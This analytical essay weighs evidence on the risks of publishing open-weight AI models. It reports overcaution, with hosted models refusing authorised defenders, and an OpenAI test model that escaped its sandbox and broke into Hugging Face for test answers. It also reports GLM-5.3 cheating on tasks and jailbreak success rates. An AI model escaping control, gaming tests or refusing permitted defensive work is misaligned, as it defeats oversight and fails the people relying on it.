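The best evidence on biology comes from trials that compare novices who have AI models with novices who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial in a real laboratory. In summer 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly gave half access to the internet alone and half access to the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

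The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks, which together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and is used by doctors in gene therapy. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use. The models ran without the companies' safety classifiers, which makes the trial more relevant to open weights, since a downloaded model doesn't come with those classifiers either.

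In the group with AI models, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the group with models became less impressed with them over the weeks.

The models did seem to help a bit with individual tasks. Of the people who had them, 69% kept human cells alive and growing, against 55% of the others, and they managed it about six days sooner. The group with the models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

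So few people finished the trial that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it doesn't show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues say their results are not an estimate of the worst case, and newer models are much better. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and advised on its design but had no authority over the design.

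Results are quite different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on written questions and programming tasks, including some about virology. Those with AI models were roughly four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Models can apparently give beginners correct answers much more easily than they can teach them practical lab skills, such as handling samples steadily and spotting contaminated cells.

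Amazon ran a larger study of planning, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In it, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used an unreleased model from the start, another had only ordinary internet tools, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

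Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as "material" only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. By this test, the model did not materially improve the biological or nuclear plans, and the experts thought even the biological plans written with its help were very unlikely to cause mass casualties. It did materially improve the radiological plans. Amazon then retrained the model, updated its content moderation system, and reported that the model no longer exceeded the limits.

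Amazon built the model and judged whether it was safe enough, so it had an interest in the result. It did publish an unwelcome finding, which is some reason to trust the rest. Retraining and a moderation system would be a less convincing repair for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloaded it could leave out the moderation system and might be able to reverse the retraining. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts had to guess which ones would work.

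Laboratory and planning trials mostly provide evidence about closed models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put open-weight models generally four to eight months behind. People can therefore probably download a model today that is at least as capable as those in the 2025 laboratory trial.

### Open models are catching up at hacking

AISI measured the hacking ability of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and reported in July 2026 that they performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, open-weight models had been six to ten months behind.

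AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks. The easiest were ones a data analyst might manage, and the hardest were for security experts. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. The main one required 32 steps in sequence, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than an older and weaker Anthropic model.

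The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run at advertised prices:

| What AISI compared | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One long attempt on a simulated network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| Average cost of a short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Average cost of a short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

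A criminal who wants to attack thousands of organisations may care more about these prices than about having the best available model. But DeepSeek V4-Pro's $1.19 attempt didn't get as far into the network, so comparing prices alone overstates its value.

AISI gave several caveats. The simulated networks had no defenders watching for intruders and were too few to support a precise estimate. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it probably slightly underestimated it. It used other companies to run the models, so its actual costs may have been different.

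The gap may also have changed since July. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. A later joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the open-weight Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American closed models. At the start of December, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two AI models solved the hardest simulated network AISI had built. Because the best models are still improving quickly, a gap of a few months could mean a large difference in ability.

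### What attackers are using

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has begun to see evidence that criminals use these models, which tests of ability can't show. Its November 2026 post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes officials' explanation that attackers were using software meant for security testing "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to hosted models without the provider's permission.

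The NCSC said the attackers weren't exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough but gave a typical attacker no new abilities. The attacks were also easy to detect, at least for now, and ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

This is evidence of harm involving open-weight models, but it doesn't show how much of the harm depends on them. Without open-weight models, some attackers would presumably buy more access from the resellers. They would pay more, and the companies that host the models would have a chance to notice them and shut them out. The marginal risk in these cases comes mostly from open-weight models being cheaper and more private to use, and nobody has measured how large that risk is.

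The rise in attacks is also very recent. In early November, when the NCSC published its annual report, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

### OpenAI tries to make its own model dangerous

A developer can estimate the marginal risk before publishing a model's weights by training the model for misuse, as an attacker would afterwards. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company trained versions of the larger model to comply with harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They compared these versions with other models.

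Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It did slightly better than existing open-weight models on some biology tests, but the team did not consider this a substantial advance. OpenAI cited these results in its decision to publish.

This is a much better test than checking whether the published version refuses bad requests, because it assumes that someone will remove the refusals. It also had limits. OpenAI wanted to release the model, and it both ran the test and set the danger level, although it asked outside experts to review the method. Its team also had limited time to improve the model, while other people can work on it for as long as they like and may later find better training methods or connect it to more powerful tools.

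The comparison with o3 is also less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI could monitor o3's users and ban them. A weaker model without those controls might still be more useful to an attacker. The comparison with other open-weight models is closer to a test of marginal risk, but that test gets easier to pass each time somebody publishes a stronger open-weight model.

### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

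The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI risk management, found that it was only a few months behind the leading closed models on hacking and biology. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

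SaferAI has an interest in showing that companies are careless, but government testers at CAISI found something similar. They judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability comparable to that of a closed model from February. They described its safeguards overall as mixed and found that these allowed the model to help develop attacks. CAISI also noted that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however good they are. SaferAI's result therefore mostly shows how much effort misuse takes for attackers unwilling to do much work. Opus 4.7's constant refusals also leave defenders without help on the same tasks.

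Z.ai trained its next model, GLM-5.3, to find software flaws. The Axios article *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These were Z.ai's own figures. On a harder test of building working attacks, GLM-5.3 came behind both models. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability and gave selected security partners access first.

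On 29 September, Anthropic published its own tests. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that the model, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks without human help. They found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious people could do, though they acknowledged that defenders could use the model too.

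Anthropic sells a competing product and had restricted its own model five months earlier, so it benefits if customers and governments think publishing weights is reckless. The comparison of safeguards also favours Anthropic, because it hosts its models. But the claim about ability has other support. An assessment CAISI published twelve days earlier also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

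Irregular, a security company that has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 could carry out some multi-stage attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in separate tests, the model broke its instructions to get correct answers. Cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is. AISI has found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so the problem isn't limited to open-weight models.

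GLM-5.3 is the best evidence so far that an open release can add serious risk. It was well ahead of earlier open-weight models, and the closed models with similar abilities had safeguards or restrictions on who could use them. The rise in attacks reported by the NCSC began around the same time, but other hacking tools were also spreading in those months, so it is too early to blame GLM-5.3.

### Can developers leave out the dangerous parts?

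If people can remove a model's refusals, a developer might do better to make sure the model never learns the dangerous material. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, AISI and other institutions tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They used automatic filters to remove documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained language models with about 7 billion weights from scratch. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing.

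The filtered models had much less knowledge of biological threats but did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. The filtered models were far more resistant to this than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

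However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt or let the model search for it. The models were also tiny by current standards. A much larger model might use ordinary biology to work out some of the missing information, and we can't tell from the study how likely that is.

Filtering has worked less well for models trained on DNA. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, published the weights of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences from a wide range of living things. The developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, and confirmed that the model was poor at tasks involving them. James Black and colleagues later fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect people, and it got better at predicting the sequences of other such viruses. It could also identify mutations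 that help the virus behind COVID-19 escape immunity, but only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.6 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Boyi Wei and colleagues also found that fine-tuning could quickly restore some of what developers had filtered out of biological models.

The two sets of results are compatible because an attacker can fine-tune a DNA model on a fairly compact collection of public sequences, while the knowledge missing from a language model is spread over many documents. Filtering is a useful safeguard when the missing material is hard to collect, but it helps much less when anyone can download the material, as Yassif warned.

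Filtering training data seems least promising as a protection against hacking. A developer can remove hacking manuals from the data, but a model skilled at understanding and repairing software will still be able to find flaws in it. Removing that ability would ruin the model for most of its customers. Filtering biology data also has drawbacks, because a scientist developing vaccines may need the knowledge that the developer removed.

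### A download that needs 64 chips

Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but very few people can run it because it needs about 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that data centres use for AI. Kapoor and colleagues reported in 2024 that an older accelerator rented for $1.80 an hour. At that price, 64 would cost about $115 an hour, or nearly $2,800 a day, and newer ones usually cost more. The larger of the two gpt-oss models runs on a single accelerator.

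A government or a successful criminal gang could easily afford to run Kimi K3 for a few days, but a teenager probably couldn't, and neither could many university departments. Most users therefore have to pay a company to run it for them, and that company can see that they are using it and might notice if they do something terrible. In this respect, very large open-weight models are a bit more like hosted ones.

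The high cost of running a large model delays students and small attackers but does little to stop the attackers with the most money. It would be unwise to rely on even this delay for long, because engineers can often compress a model to run on fewer chips, and chips become cheaper. The companies that run open-weight models also vary in how closely they monitor their customers, and an attacker can choose the one that monitors them least.

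### Harms too rare for a trial

The worst misuse of a model might be starting a pandemic. Even if that is extremely unlikely, it could account for most of the expected harm, and we can learn very little about it from the existing studies.

The problem is partly arithmetic. If nobody in a group of 77 people succeeds at something, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%. A danger that matters could be far smaller than that. Suppose that 1,000 people with murderous intentions download a model, and that it gives each of them an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one will do so because of the model is

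1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000,

or roughly 10%. These numbers are invented, but no affordable trial could rule them out. Researchers would need about 30,000 people with the model to expect even three successes.

The trials' participants were also the wrong people for measuring the greatest danger. Hong and colleagues recruited law-abiding beginners, and Gupta and colleagues excluded anyone with much expertise. The greatest danger may come from a trained biologist who is stuck on one step, or from a small group working for years. We can't learn much about either from an eight-week trial, and researchers can't ethically ask anyone to make an actual biological weapon.

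Kapoor and colleagues admit that their framework doesn't cover "unknown unknowns", meaning risks nobody has thought of. Known risks are also becoming harder to test for. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that the best models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, and it proposes that developers set in advance the conditions that would trigger a new evaluation. This is sensible, but the new evaluation may come too late for a model whose weights are already public.

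None of this proves that open weights will cause a catastrophe. Someone could make up equally alarming numbers about public libraries, and few people would close libraries because of them. Measurements so far give more reason for concern about hacking than about biological threats.

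## Whom does withholding a model delay?

Withholding a dangerous model works only against people who couldn't soon get something similar another way. A spy agency may be able to steal the weights or build its own model, and a criminal gang may buy access from a reseller. A volunteer who maintains software that hospitals depend on probably can't do any of these things, so withholding the model could delay the volunteer more than the spies. Nobody has measured how often that happens, but researchers have worked out what it depends on.

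### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Before his dissertation, which covers the release of GPT-2, Toby Shevlane wrote a more general analysis with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then also at Oxford. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) examines when publishing research increases misuse and when it reduces it. The analysis leaves out the other benefits of publishing, such as better science and economic growth, so research that somewhat increases misuse could still be worth publishing.

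How much attackers gain depends on:

- whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from other attackers
- whether they read research and understand it
- how much of what they need is in the publication, and how much money and skill they would have to add
- whether they can turn defensive knowledge into a better attack, for example by studying a detector to learn how to avoid it

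How much defenders gain depends on:

- whether they would have found the knowledge anyway, or already knew about the danger
- whether they can understand and apply it
- how many more people will start working on a solution
- whether there is a good solution to find
- how difficult and expensive it is to get the solution to everyone who needs it

Publication makes the most difference to attackers who are skilled enough to use the research but not to have done it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". Different parts of a release help different people. A new idea is most useful to experts who hadn't thought of it. Code helps less skilled people, since an expert could write it after reading the paper. Weights are especially useful to people who can't afford to train a model.

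Researchers often defend publishing risky work by saying that somebody else would publish it soon. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted them to ignore this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a sensible way to choose a norm, and it deals with the problem of ten companies each adding a small marginal risk. But it doesn't help a developer predict whether withholding a particular model will work, because that depends on what other people will do, such as the Brown students who copied GPT-2 without waiting for the field to agree.

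### Why AI may differ from software flaws

Both sides of the argument over GPT-2 drew comparisons to computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", an older name for coordinated disclosure. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, justified publishing his team's model by comparing it to security research, where people need access to dangerous tools to guard against them. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, pointed out that software flaws often stay secret for only about a month, while OpenAI was withholding its model for much longer.

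Shevlane and Dafoe thought these comparisons were hasty. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because a patch can remove it quickly and cheaply, but publication helps defenders less in other fields. For example, a blueprint for a uranium enrichment machine doesn't help anyone build a shelter that better withstands a nuclear attack.

Many misuses of AI take advantage of how people behave. Shevlane and Dafoe mention criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that can't be patched like a software flaw. Software that detects fake voices might help, but a company would have to monitor its employees' calls and put up with false alarms. Attackers can also adapt to a detector. When the team behind Grover removed the fake articles that its detector could catch, the rest were harder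 to detect, at least until it retrained the detector on them.

They also expected large technology companies to do much of the defending. A company like Facebook employs many AI researchers, so it would probably discover a new technique on its own, while most attackers would not. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

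Their argument fits fake text and fake voices better than it fits the hacking abilities that worry people now. If an AI model finds a flaw in a program, someone can write a patch. But a strong model can find a great many flaws, and somebody has to fix each one and get users to install the fix, so spreading solutions becomes the main difficulty. The defenders have also changed, and now include people who maintain free software in their spare time. They could never have built a frontier model themselves, so publication may help them more than it would have helped Facebook.

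### Putting numbers on the delay

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) expresses several of these factors as equations for three groups of people. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, will look for a substitute if they can't get the model. Opportunistic attackers misuse whatever is easy to get. Defenders are a scattered population of software maintainers and organisations with systems to protect.

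A substitute is another way to get an adequate version of the withheld capability, such as through a rival's model, theft or independent development. It only has to be adequate for the task at hand. For example, a weaker model might find software flaws just as well even if it can't write reliable patches.

Nobody knows in advance when a group will get a substitute, so Commey treats the waiting time as random. The simplest assumption is that a group has the same chance of succeeding each day, however long it has been trying. Its substitution rate, *λ*, says how quickly this tends to happen, and its average wait is 1/*λ* years. The paper's baseline values are:

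- for sophisticated adversaries, *λ*ₛ = 0.95, an average wait of about 13 months
- for defenders, *λ*ᴅ = 0.70, an average wait of about 17 months

If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, the rates of those routes add. An adversary that could steal the weights at a rate of 0.30 and get a rival's model at 0.65 would have a total rate of 0.95.

Commey then calculates how much time each group can expect to spend with the capability, counting later years less. The discount rate, *ρ*, is 0.35 a year, so access a year from now counts about 70% as much as access today. A group that gets a substitute at time *T* and keeps it has a discounted access of

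∫ from *T* to ∞ of *e*^(−*ρt*) d*t* = *e*^(−*ρT*)/*ρ*.

Since *T* is random, we need the average of *e*^(−*ρT*). With a constant substitution rate, the probability density of *T* is *λe*^(−*λT*), and the average is

∫ from 0 to ∞ of *λe*^(−*λT*) *e*^(−*ρT*) d*T* = *λ*/(*λ* + *ρ*).

Dividing by *ρ* gives the expected discounted access:

*A* = *λ* / [*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*)].

With the baseline numbers, this comes to

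- 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30) ≈ 2.09 years for sophisticated adversaries
- 0.70 / (0.35 × 1.05) ≈ 1.90 years for defenders

If the developer published the model at once, each group would have 1/0.35, or about 2.86, discounted years. Withholding it delays both groups, but the adversaries lose about 0.77 discounted years and the defenders lose about 0.95, nearly a quarter more.

*A* rises with *λ*, so adversaries who find substitutes faster than defenders end up with more access. The formula gives the size of this difference for given rates, and at the baseline it is only about two months.

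A government may care more about who has the capability on a particular date. The chance that a group has found a substitute after *t* years is 1 − *e*^(−*λt*). After one year, that is about 61% for the adversaries and 50% for the defenders. Publishing the model would have raised both to 100%, by about 39 percentage points for the adversaries and 50 for the defenders.

However, a group that gains more access may not gain more capability. The baseline also assumes that the model is more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95). Multiplying each group's gain in access by these values gives about 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders, which is nearly equal. If defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do, release helps adversaries more. In Commey's example, where the substitution rates are 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds about 3.7 times as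 much for adversaries as for defenders.

Withholding a model delays opportunistic attackers most, because they have few other ways of getting a strong one. They therefore receive almost the full benefit of an open release, which makes release look even worse than a comparison of only spies and software maintainers would suggest.

### A substitute that arrives for everyone at once

Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. This is a reasonable assumption for stolen models, but not for open-weight models, the most common substitute, because everyone can download them on the same day. The leading open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones at hacking.

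We can use the formula to estimate roughly how much this matters. Suppose rivals publish adequate open-weight models at a rate of 2 a year (an average wait of six months) and both groups can use them immediately. Adding this to the baseline rates raises the adversaries' rate to 2.95 and the defenders' to 2.70. The difference in their discounted access falls from about two months to about nine days. Withholding the original model then delays both groups less, but it also gives the adversaries little advantage.

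Defenders may take longer to start using a model they can download, because they lack the computers to run it or their employer's lawyers object to a foreign model. Commey warns that the delay between two companies' releases is not the same as the time a particular person needs to get a useful substitute. We can't determine *λ*ₛ or *λ*ᴅ from the AI Security Institute's measurements of open-weight models.

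### How likely are defenders to finish first?

A developer can avoid some of this problem by giving selected defenders the model early, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. In the version Commey studies, the developer publishes the weights when this defender-first window ends. The defenders get a head start only if they put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the window closes. Besides having the model, they need to write patches, test them and get people to install them.

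Let *μ* be the rate at which defenders finish this work and *τ* the length of the window. The probability density for finishing at time *t* is *μe*^(−*μt*), and the chance that the adversaries still have no substitute by then is *e*^(−*λ*ₛ*t*). Multiplying these and adding up over the whole window gives the chance that the defenders finish first:

∫ from 0 to *τ* of *μe*^(−*μt*) *e*^(−*λ*ₛ*t*) d*t* = [*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*ₛ)] × [1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*ₛ)*τ*)].

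At the baseline, *μ* is 2.5, so defenders need about five months on average. For a one-year window, the formula gives a chance of (2.5/3.45) × (1 − *e*^(−3.45)), or about 0.70. Commey also gives a much worse example, in which defenders need two years on average and adversaries find a substitute in three months. The chance is then (0.5/4.5) × (1 − *e*^(−4.5)), or about 0.11.

The difference between these results comes from both speeds, as the same formula shows when only one of them changes:

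| Average time defenders need | Adversaries need about 13 months | Adversaries need 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 months | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| 2 years | 0.26 | 0.11 |

Lengthening the window would hardly help in either of Commey's examples. Even if the developer never published the model, the chances would rise only to 0.72 and 0.11. But shortening the window can do real damage. A three-month window would reduce the baseline chance to about 0.42. If defenders are slow, a developer would do better to pay for more people to write and install patches than to lengthen the window. Commey suggests tying the end of the window to progress, such as tested patches and help for organisations that couldn't manage alone.

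These figures are probably too optimistic about real windows in at least one way. The calculation assumes that no selected defender leaks the model and that every patch works. It also treats the defenders as one group that finishes on a single day, though a bank may be safe months before a small town's water company.

### Which release policy comes out best?

Delay is only part of Commey's calculation. The full version compares four policies by adding up their benefits, such as privacy and competition, and subtracting the harm they allow. It also includes a cost for publishing weights that nobody can recall. The policies are:

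- controlled access, in which the developer hosts the model or decides who can use it
- a defender-first window, followed by open weights with safeguards
- immediate release of open weights with safeguards
- immediate release of open weights with hardly any restrictions

Commey assumes that safeguards on open weights make a model 13% less useful to defenders but prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse, since many opportunists won't bother to remove them. The 62% figure seems high for a model like GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's dangerous requests.

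The defender-first window does best at the baseline, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. But its best length is 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, and Commey warns against taking this as a recommendation.

Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs and recorded which policy came out best each time. Repeating the exercise with wider ranges for the inputs changed the results a lot:

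| Policy | Share of wins, main ranges | Share of wins, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With narrower ranges, controlled access won only 7.7% of the time, and open weights with few restrictions won 0.5%. Of the defender-first window's 642 wins in the main exercise, 118 were nearly ties.

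Commey chose the ranges to illustrate how the considerations interact and didn't estimate any of them from data, so these percentages don't measure the chance that a policy is right. Equally well-justified ranges could make controlled access look much better or much worse.

The results are more informative about which disagreements matter. Controlled access won 2.5% of the time when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and 38.2% when it was in the highest. The speed at which adversaries find substitutes mattered less. Controlled access won 25.3% of the time when they were slowest and 12.9% when they were fastest. So even someone who is sure that foreign spies will get the model anyway can reasonably want to keep it from everyone else.

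The assumed benefits of openness matter at least as much. Commey's baseline assumes that open weights with safeguards bring more than four times the general benefit of controlled access each year. The main exercise varied the size of this advantage but never removed it. Controlled access won 31.5% of the time when the advantage was smallest and 6.5% when it was largest. The good results for open weights are therefore less convincing for a reader who thinks a cheap hosted service provides most of what people want from AI.

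Using these equations for a real decision would require measuring how long adversaries and defenders each take to get a substitute, how quickly access leads to working protection, and how much harm newly equipped opportunists would do. It would also require measuring how much extra defensive work broad access produces and how often a hosted model's safeguards hinder legitimate defenders. Commey lists all of these as unmeasured, though there is some evidence on the last.

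### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large share of the world's open-weight models and datasets. The agent stole passwords and other credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wanted to use AI models to work out what the agent had done, because the log contained more than 17,000 events, far too many for people to read quickly.

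The company first tried leading hosted models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The team then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and completed the analysis. The team said AI let it do in hours what would usually take days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

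Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the company later identified the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had "refused a large part of that work". Commey, writing afterward, still described the providers as unnamed.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attack came from its own models during a test of their hacking ability. For the test, OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' tendency to refuse and left out the safeguards it uses for customers. The models escaped the isolated test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

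Safeguards delayed a defender responding to an attack, and an open-weight model was useful because its provider couldn't refuse. Hugging Face's account gives defenders a good reason to have such a model ready before an attack, but it is weak evidence about whether developers should publish their best models. The attacker was a developer's own system, including a prototype that the company never meant to release, so neither publishing nor withholding weights would have stopped it. Also, nobody has compared GLM-5.2 with a closed model whose safeguards were off, and the closed model might have done the job better.

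Hugging Face is also an unusual victim. Unlike most hospitals, it had the computers and engineers to run a large model during an emergency, and its business depends on people using open models. It didn't present its experience as an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Providers can help defenders without publishing weights. After the break-in, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users. If Hugging Face had already been in such a programme, it might have been able to use a closed model from the start, although it would still have had to send the stolen credentials to another company. Commey suggests that providers could offer an emergency mode for identified responders, or that important organisations could keep an approved, unpublished model on their own premises.

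### How often do models refuse defenders?

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, provide some broader evidence. They collected 2,390 requests that students made to AI models during an American competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers, so every request came from somebody with permission to do the work. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, a figure that includes vague or watered-down answers.

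The refusal rate depended heavily on the task. Models refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems more secure, 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software and 18.9% of requests about responding to an attack. They refused none of the requests to analyse logs, which was the task Hugging Face needed done, but the students' logs may have contained fewer live attack commands than Hugging Face's.

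Telling a model that the work was authorised seemed to make it more likely to refuse. The refusal rate was 21.8% for requests that mentioned permission and 11.6% for the others. Students may have mentioned permission mainly when a request sounded suspicious, which could explain some of the gap. But when Campbell and colleagues reworded the refused requests to leave out the claim of permission, the rate for that group fell to 13.7%. Perhaps the models had learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often pretend to be security researchers.

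Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6% of requests, compared with 10.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 19.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Defenders could therefore meet refusals from an open-weight model too, though they could fine-tune it to refuse less. The gap between the two closed models was larger than the gap between GPT-4o and Llama, which suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce refusals without publishing anything. All three models date from 2024, so current refusal rates could be quite different.

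### Does openness make companies race?

Commey's calculations start with a finished model, but what companies publish also affects how fast their rivals build the next one. Connor Leahy had this worry about GPT-3.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that publishing code and ideas would spread existing techniques faster in the short term. The effect on later research is harder to predict. If a law or custom made every company publish, companies would earn less from their ideas and might invest less in finding new ones, though they would also waste less effort repeating each other's work. A single company that decides to be more open probably speeds up progress, because its rivals can use its ideas and still have reason to invest in their own.

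Bostrom was most concerned about the period when somebody is close to building extremely advanced AI. Suppose one company is two years ahead. It can spend six months making its system safer and still finish first. But if everyone has been sharing their code and discoveries, its lead might be a few weeks, and any precaution that takes longer could make it lose the race. He thought openness about safety methods and a company's goals was likely to be good, and that letting outsiders contribute to safety work seemed desirable. Openness might also stop a small group from keeping the benefits of AI to itself.

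In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modelled a similar race mathematically, in which each team can neglect safety to improve its chance of finishing first. The danger can increase when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other and, more surprisingly, when they know more about each other's abilities.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion about one kind of openness. It models three companies in the period after AI automates the engineering of AI systems but before it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing to devote to making its AI more capable. More research shortens this period, but in Gan's baseline it also increases the chance of a catastrophe that would ruin all three.

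A company will accept another month of delay if that removes enough danger. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, where a small value such as 0.01 means roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe. The amount that a month's delay must remove depends on the circumstances:

- If a rule slows all three companies together, 0.0025 is enough to make up for receiving their profits later.
- If a company slows down alone, it removes only a third as much danger, so the requirement triples to 0.0075.
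- If the company also loses ground in the contest to become the market leader, that adds another 0.075, for a total of about 0.083.

A racing company therefore accepts a month's delay only if it gains about 33 times as much safety as the three companies would require if they decided jointly. In Gan's main example, racing companies get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 6%.

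Now suppose that every company immediately publishes everything it learns about improving AI. They all advance together, so none can win by working faster. Extra research by one company shortens the period by only a third as much as extra research by all three would, so the company's benefit from speed and the danger it adds shrink in the same proportion. Gan shows that the companies would then slow to the same pace as under a common rule, without anyone imposing one.

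Many of the numbers are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the strength of the contest so that the companies would choose to race at that speed. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25%, a common rule reduces it by about 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main example. If the chance is below roughly 12%, no strength of contest makes the companies race at the assumed speed. In the main example, the companies would spend 0.06% of their computing on improving their AI under the common rule, which is close to stopping.

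Gan acknowledges that real openness falls short of this ideal. Companies publish late, which gives them a head start, and keep some research private. Foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out, can also read what the companies publish.

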